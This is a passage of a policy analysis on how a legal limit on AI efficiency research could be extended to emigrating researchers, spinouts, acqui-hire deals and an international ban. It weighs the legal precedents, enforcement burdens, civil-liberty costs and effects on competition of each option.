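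Evidence on how people react to pressure comes mostly from the United States. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues counted 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in America and left between 2010 and 2021. Yearly departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over the period, growing faster after 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The pandemic and better-paid posts in China probably contributed, so the campaign cannot explain the whole increase. But it was meant to keep knowledge in the country, and many of the scientists the researchers surveyed said it made them feel unsafe there.

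AI researchers have been less likely to leave. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to a Carnegie Endowment study published that year. Salaries, chips and colleagues kept them there without exit controls. A research limit would remove one of those attractions for people who wanted to do efficiency research, so they would probably return to China at a higher rate than in the past.

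A foreign laboratory may not need recruits from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston at Stanford examined the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Over half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had some experience at an American institution. Those who returned to China may well have brought useful knowledge, but DeepSeek still came close to the American frontier with mostly Chinese-trained staff.

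The figure politicians quote most often comes from a 2022 report by the company Strider Technologies, which found that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, moved to China to do research between 1987 and 2021. Some later contributed to work on hypersonic missiles and submarines. Strider sells intelligence about such risks to companies and governments, so it benefits from their concern. The count averages fewer than five people a year. Only 15 of the 162 had been permanent staff, and most of the others were visitors or held short research posts. The report does not give the number of comparable scientists who stayed in the United States, and the count does not show how much of what the 162 knew was secret.

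Los Alamos is still a useful warning. It had clearances, guards and criminal penalties that no AI company can match, yet people with relevant skills left. Most of them presumably broke no law. They had worked on open science alongside the secret programmes, and the laboratory had originally invited many of them from China.

### How much the border matters

How much moves abroad matter depends on domestic law. In the high case from the earlier calculation, research outside licensed developers continues at 30% of its original level. If a tenth of that research takes place abroad, which is also an assumption, a perfect exit ban would still leave the total at about 30%, because researchers who could not emigrate would join startups in their own country. They might even work faster at home, with more money and chips.

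If the government first closed the domestic routes, whether researchers could leave the country would matter a great deal. If the number who emigrate stayed the same, only the foreign 3% would remain, and efficiency would improve about 1.2-fold over five years, compared with 5.2-fold in the high case. But some people who had planned to work at a domestic startup would go abroad instead. If half of the domestic research moved abroad, the total would be 16.5% and the five-year gain about 2.5-fold.

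An ordinary move abroad would also slow a researcher's work, at least for a while, because the researcher would need a visa, join a new team and have access to fewer chips. American controls on chip exports could make the chip shortage last in some countries. Allied governments could further reduce the loss of researchers by adopting the same research limit, which would leave fewer places to go. Without their agreement, a country that restricts its own laboratories can slow the researchers who leave, but it has few lawful ways to stop them from leaving.

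## Extending the rule to spinouts and to individual researchers

A government has little power over a researcher who has emigrated, but it can change the law to cover one who leaves a licensed developer and stays in the country. It could extend the research limit to the researcher's new company, to the researcher personally, or to everyone. The wider versions would leave less research outside the limit, but they would restrict many people who have never worked for a licensed developer.

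### Counting related companies together

Ball and Ramakrishnan name four existing doctrines that could stop a developer from splitting up to stay below a spending threshold. Under veil piercing, a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners, usually because they have abused it. Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. In labour law, the integrated enterprise test treats several companies as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether one company controls another. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such doctrines to work especially well in frontier AI because there are so few large developers that a sham division would be obvious.

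The labour test is closest to what a research limit would need, because courts have used it to apply a size threshold. In a 1965 case on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list, the US Supreme Court added the revenue of a radio station in Mobile, Alabama, to that of its sister stations and found the group large enough to fall under federal labour regulators' jurisdiction. The Court considered whether the companies shared owners, managers, operations and control over labour relations. Veil piercing is less dependable. In a 1966 New York case, also on the list, a man had split a taxi fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable for an accident just because he had split the fleet this way.

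Under federal banking law, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of a class of voting shares or chooses most of the directors. Regulators can also find that a company with a smaller stake controls the bank if it has other influence, for instance through contracts.

| Test | The developer's own subsidiary | A spinout in which the developer holds 15% | A spinout with new investors only |
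|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Covered if the developer set it up to evade the rule | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Integrated enterprise | Covered | Covered if the two share managers and operations | Not covered |
| Common control, as in banking | Covered | Covered if contracts or board seats add influence | Not covered |

None of these tests covers an independent spinout, because they all require a common owner or manager and the spinout shares neither with its founders' old employer. The founders may have left against that employer's wishes, and the employer gains nothing from the spinout's success.

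A legislature could lower the threshold for control, for example by treating any shareholding above 5% as a link. That might cover some of the new laboratories that Google has backed. Founders could respond by refusing money from licensed developers, but the rule would still stop those developers from profiting from research that their own licences forbade.

### Waiting for the spinout to grow

A spending threshold will cover a spinout once it spends enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold, $1 billion spent last calendar year or planned for this one, averages about $83 million a month.

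Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop has raised $1.2 billion. If it spends the money evenly over two years, it will stay well below the threshold. Even if it spends the money evenly over 12 months, it will exceed the threshold only if more than ten of those months fall in the same calendar year. A richer laboratory could spend nearly $2 billion in 12 months without needing a licence, by spending half before the new year and half after. A rolling 12-month total would remove this loophole.

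The words "plans to spend" help, but they are hard to apply to a startup whose plans depend on its next fundraising. Kwon (2026, in Korean), in *Nvidia's roundabout acquisition of a leading open-source AI developer*, describes a letter to shareholders from the founders of Poolside, a startup that builds coding models. The founders wrote that they had needed $2 billion for a large cluster of chips in late 2025. They could not raise it within six weeks and lost the cluster. If the whole $2 billion had been due in one year, the trigger would have covered Poolside because of a plan it could not pay for. If Poolside had rented the same cluster for three years at an even rate, it would have spent about $670 million a year and could have stayed outside the trigger.

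A spinout could also dispute whether its work meets the definition of research. One that tested cheaper training methods on tiny models and sold the methods to others could claim that it was not developing a general-purpose model. The regulator would answer that the definition also mentions foreseeable results, and that powerful models were a foreseeable result of this work.

Congress could lower the threshold. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new laboratories with a total of $40 billion over about three years. That is an average of at most $330 million a year each, so a threshold of $100 million would cover many more of them, but the money is so unevenly spread that some of the smaller ones would still fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a high threshold an advantage, because it spares startups and reduces the pressure towards a few dominant companies. Many past innovations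 needed only a single server of chips, and a threshold low enough to cover every group that has one would in effect apply to everyone.

### When a team carries on the work

British competition law has a test based on the movement of staff instead of shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the startup that made the chatbot Pi, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring, but it did not buy the company.

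The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether this was a merger. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it asked whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the law defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A company that buys computers and recruits engineers on the open market acquires only "bare assets", even if some of them come from a rival. It acquires an enterprise if together they let it continue what the other business was doing.

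Microsoft argued that the staff had resigned individually and that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to others. The CMA replied that the substance of a transaction matters more than its form. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring people individually. Its job offers had also depended on the agreement not to sue.

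The CMA concluded that the core team and its know-how would have been enough without the licence. It then cleared the deal, because Pi had too few users to put much pressure on competitors.

The European Commission reached a similar view, finding that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position while Inflection moved to a different business, according to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024). But a court ruling had just narrowed the Commission's power to review small deals, and the Commission took no decision, as The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports. Inflection had only about 70 staff. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025) notes that such startups rarely reach the size at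 which merger rules apply. A research limit could avoid that problem by covering teams of any size.

Under a continuity test, a new company would need a licence if a team from a licensed developer carried on its restricted project there. American labour law already has a similar rule, which applies even without a contract between the old company and the new one. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), a former executive and a customer of a failed textile business set up a new company, which bought the old plant and hired many of its workers. The Supreme Court held that the new company had to bargain with the workers' union, because most of its staff came from the old business and did much the same jobs.

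A typical AI spinout would be a harder case than either of these. Nearly all of Inflection's staff moved, and the parties put the terms in writing. A group that leaves a large developer is a small part of it, and the smaller the group, the more its departure looks like ordinary recruitment. Three of the four former colleagues who joined David Silver at Ineffable Intelligence in September had worked with him on AlphaStar, but that project had ended years earlier, so a regulator would struggle to show that they were continuing it. A founder who leaves alone would not count as a team, however much of the work he or she remembers.

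Founders could also structure their companies to avoid the test. Suppose the law covers a company if more than half its researchers come from the same restricted programme. Ten former colleagues could avoid it by hiring ten outsiders. If the law instead covers any company with five or more of them, the ten could form three companies that share their results. The regulator would then need the integrated enterprise test to treat the three as one company.

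### Deals that move the team but not the company

Large companies now commonly absorb startups through arrangements like Microsoft's with Inflection. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind agreed to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. *The company is not the capability* (Obhan and Chimni) discusses an earlier and much larger deal between Google and the coding startup Windsurf. Nvidia has used the same structure with the chip designer Groq and with Poolside. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) notes that the letter about the Poolside deal expressly states that it is not an acquisition.

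| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Staff who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all of about 70 |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and some researchers |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | Most of the company, including the founder |
| Google and Contextual AI | May 2026 | About $100 million | More than 20 researchers |
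| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion | 109 staff offered jobs |

Poolside remains a separate company. *Nvidia plans to spend $6 billion on a licence for Poolside's AI models* (Yang, in Chinese) reports that Nvidia was also investing $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion.

Under a research limit, a licensed developer could use a deal like this to obtain research it was not allowed to do. A spinout would find a cheaper way to train models, and the developer would then license the method and hire the team. The staff would again be subject to the research limit, but the method would be finished, and the developer could use it unless its regulatory licence also forbade that. The deal could also work in the other direction. A developer might give a departing team a non-exclusive licence to its unfinished efficiency work in return for shares or access to the results. That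 contract would at least help a regulator prove that the spinout was continuing the developer's project.

American competition law does not yet have an equivalent of the CMA's decision. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the department may have trouble proving this because merger law mostly concerns who controls a company, and Nvidia's non-exclusive licence left Groq in control of itself. The department could seek fines, but it is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. Congress would therefore do better to write a continuity test into the research limit than to rely on merger law.

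### Rules that follow the person

If the duty fell on the researcher, nobody would have to decide whether two companies were connected. The mildest version would require former staff of licensed developers to tell a regulator about each new job and what they worked on. A stricter one would make them ask permission first, as Australia does for some foreign defence work. The strictest would forbid them to do restricted research anywhere while the limit lasted.

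Notice alone would not stop any research, because the work would remain legal at the new company. But Congress could wait to see what it learned from the notices before trying anything harsher.

The number of people involved is small enough for any of these schemes. Scher and colleagues, whose 2025 draft agreement would restrict AI research internationally, counted 2,708 people whom six developers had named as contributors to their models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic, xAI and others do not publish such lists, so the team raised its estimate to about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. The team thinks only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and cites David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget.

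The burden on officials depends more on what they have to approve than on how many people they supervise. If 15% of the 5,000 changed employer in a year, the regulator would receive 750 notices. If each of those people then needed permission for every new project for three years, and changed project twice a year, the regulator would eventually have to decide 4,500 requests a year, compared with about ten a year for assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. It could reduce the workload by covering only the few hundred people who matter most, but a register of their names would be very useful to foreign recruiters.

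A personal ban would have to cover advice as well as laboratory work. Otherwise a former employee could tell a colleague which experiments had failed and leave the colleague to run the next one. Even a ban that covered advice would miss researchers who never worked for a licensed developer and learned their methods at a university or from published papers.

### A ban for everyone

A legislature could instead adopt a content-based rule that forbids the research to everyone. Scher and colleagues propose this in a draft agreement meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²².

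Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered groups of chips, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would classify the research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

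Member countries would have to prevent prohibited research by anyone in their territory, and could not assist it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft aims to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, so a researcher could not escape the prohibition by moving to another member country. Members would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans against countries that stayed outside the coalition, and could attack AI hardware as a last resort.

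Article VIII covers training methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing power a model needs, a phrase that would be hard to apply to efficiency research because progress often comes in small steps. Twenty improvements of 10% each, none of them dramatic, compound to a gain of about 6.7-fold. Officials interpreting the categories would have to treat a series of small gains as one large one, or forbid the small gains too.

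Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and gave people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they had made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, and place auditors inside organisations that had done such work. The article also provides for monitoring where former researchers are employed. Scher and colleagues cite the payments to former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent, but the comparison is loose because those scientists applied for the money, while researchers would be monitored whether or not they agreed to it.

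In a 2026 paper, Scher describes 28 possible ways to check compliance. Many would apply to organisations that had declared themselves. Software could review their code for new training methods, researchers could register plans before starting, and groups of at least five employees could certify that no forbidden work was under way. For secret projects, Scher relies most on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

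Small clusters of chips would be the hardest to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every group of eight H100s in the world, and a cluster of that size is enough for much efficiency research. The case for a universal ban therefore depends less on detection than on most people obeying the law. Investors would withdraw, universities would refuse to host the work, and researchers would worry about prison and their reputations. Scher says the earlier guess that effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level is speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is.

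A rough calculation shows why a universal ban might achieve more than a rule for former staff. Suppose licensed developers did 70% of the relevant research before the limit and everyone else did 30%. The earlier estimates imply that 1% to 30% of the developers' share would move elsewhere. Suppose also, as before, that at full effort the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and that progress is proportional to effort.

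| Rule | Research that continues | Efficiency gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed developers only | 31–51% | 5.4 to 16.5-fold |
| The same, plus a continuity test that stops half of the displacement | 30–41% | 5.3 to 9.3-fold |
| The same, plus a personal ban that stops all displacement | 30% | 5.2-fold |
| Everyone, at Scher's guess | 1–10% | 1.06 to 1.7-fold |

The 70% is an assumption, and a perfect personal ban is unrealistic. But no rule about departing staff can reduce the research that was always done outside licensed developers, so the total cannot fall below that amount. If few people leave to continue the work, a personal ban adds almost nothing. The last row also assumes that other countries join. A universal ban in the United States alone would not affect foreign research, and Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six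 months of an American pause.

### Free speech and fair procedure

In the United States, the Constitution would limit all the broader versions of the rule, but Congress has more room to restrict experiments than papers. Since 2002, it has required any laboratory that handles certain dangerous pathogens to register and its staff to pass a federal security check. A ban on large training experiments could follow that model. A ban on teaching or publishing efficiency methods would restrict speech directly, and *The Progressive* case did not settle whether the government may do that.

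Encryption is a closer parallel than the hydrogen bomb. Until 1996 the government treated most strong encryption software as a military item, so publishing it abroad needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code could be speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling, so the precedent is weak. An efficiency method is also usually code with an explanation, so its author could make the same argument.

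The government would also have precedents to cite. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But the law covers only patent applicants and lets them claim compensation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but stressed that people could still say what they liked independently. A law against helping a particular foreign laboratory might survive on that reasoning, but a ban on publishing to the world would be harder to defend.

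A criminal law must also tell people clearly enough what it forbids, and few researchers could say with confidence whether a new method would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. A law that applied to everyone could not leave the details to confidential licence terms, so it would either reveal the forbidden methods or stay too vague to enforce fairly.

Officials could reduce the vagueness by naming forbidden subjects as they arise. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to temporarily add new drugs to the list of banned substances. Researchers could also ask for a binding answer on whether a project is allowed before starting it.

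A permission scheme for individuals would need hearings as well. William Greene, an engineer and executive at a private defence contractor, lost his security clearance and then his job because of statements by people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised that procedure. An AI researcher whom a regulator barred from a job on secret evidence would have a similar complaint. The scheme would be easier to defend if Congress gave applicants the reasons, a quick decision and an appeal to a judge, but it would be slower and reveal more about the forbidden research.

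### Surveillance and mistakes

Some of Scher's mechanisms are mild, such as a secure telephone line for whistleblowers. Others would put monitoring software on work devices or require researchers to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Under the draft agreement, an American researcher might have to answer questions from Chinese officials about past work, although the US government could supervise the interview.

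Software could review the code and pass only suspicious cases to a person, which would reduce the intrusion. Governments could also concentrate on organisations with many chips and leave individuals alone unless a court approved a search. Both safeguards would make it easier to hide a small project. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar case, the use and possession of dangerous models, and conclude that strict rules would seriously endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

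Monitoring a larger group puts many more innocent people under suspicion. Suppose that 200 people are secretly doing forbidden research, and that a screening system flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. If the government monitors the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, and all 200 offenders are among them, the system flags 180 offenders and 240 innocent people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If the government monitors all of them, and the same 200 are the offenders, the system flags the same 180 offenders and 3,490 innocent people, who make up about 95% of those flagged.

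A continuity test would produce a different kind of error. Inflection's team included administrators and recruiters, and a carelessly drafted statute might treat such employees as taking restricted research with them. The test should therefore apply only to people who had worked on the restricted project.

### Permitted research and competition

Researchers who cannot tell where a ban begins will stay well away from it, and universities' lawyers may insist on a wider margin. Safety research would suffer because it uses many of the same tools as the banned research. A team that studies how a model represents knowledge may discover that half of the model is unnecessary, which is also an efficiency gain. Scher's proposal to review plans in advance would catch some accidental violations, but Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

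A personal rule could also harm safety work. If anyone who joined a licensed developer had to report to a regulator for years afterwards, a young safety researcher might choose a university instead and never have access to the most advanced models. A legislature could exempt people who had worked only on safety, but developers would then have a reason to label more jobs as safety work. The law could better protect researchers by guaranteeing that nobody would be punished for a project officials had approved, even if it unexpectedly produced a forbidden method, as long as the researcher reported the result.

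Established companies might also benefit from a broader ban. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from competition law so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits.

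An actor-based research limit mostly avoids this criticism, because it restrains the largest companies and leaves startups free. Each extension weakens that defence. A continuity test makes it riskier for a team to leave and start a competitor, so it helps large developers keep their staff. A universal ban prevents a newcomer from making up for a shortage of chips with better methods, which is a small company's best chance of catching up.

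The large companies would give up the same research, and a cap on training compute would stop them from using all their chips on one model. But they would keep the unpublished methods they had already developed. Congress could make them license those methods to smaller rivals at a reasonable price. That would help competition, but it would also let more companies train powerful models with little compute.
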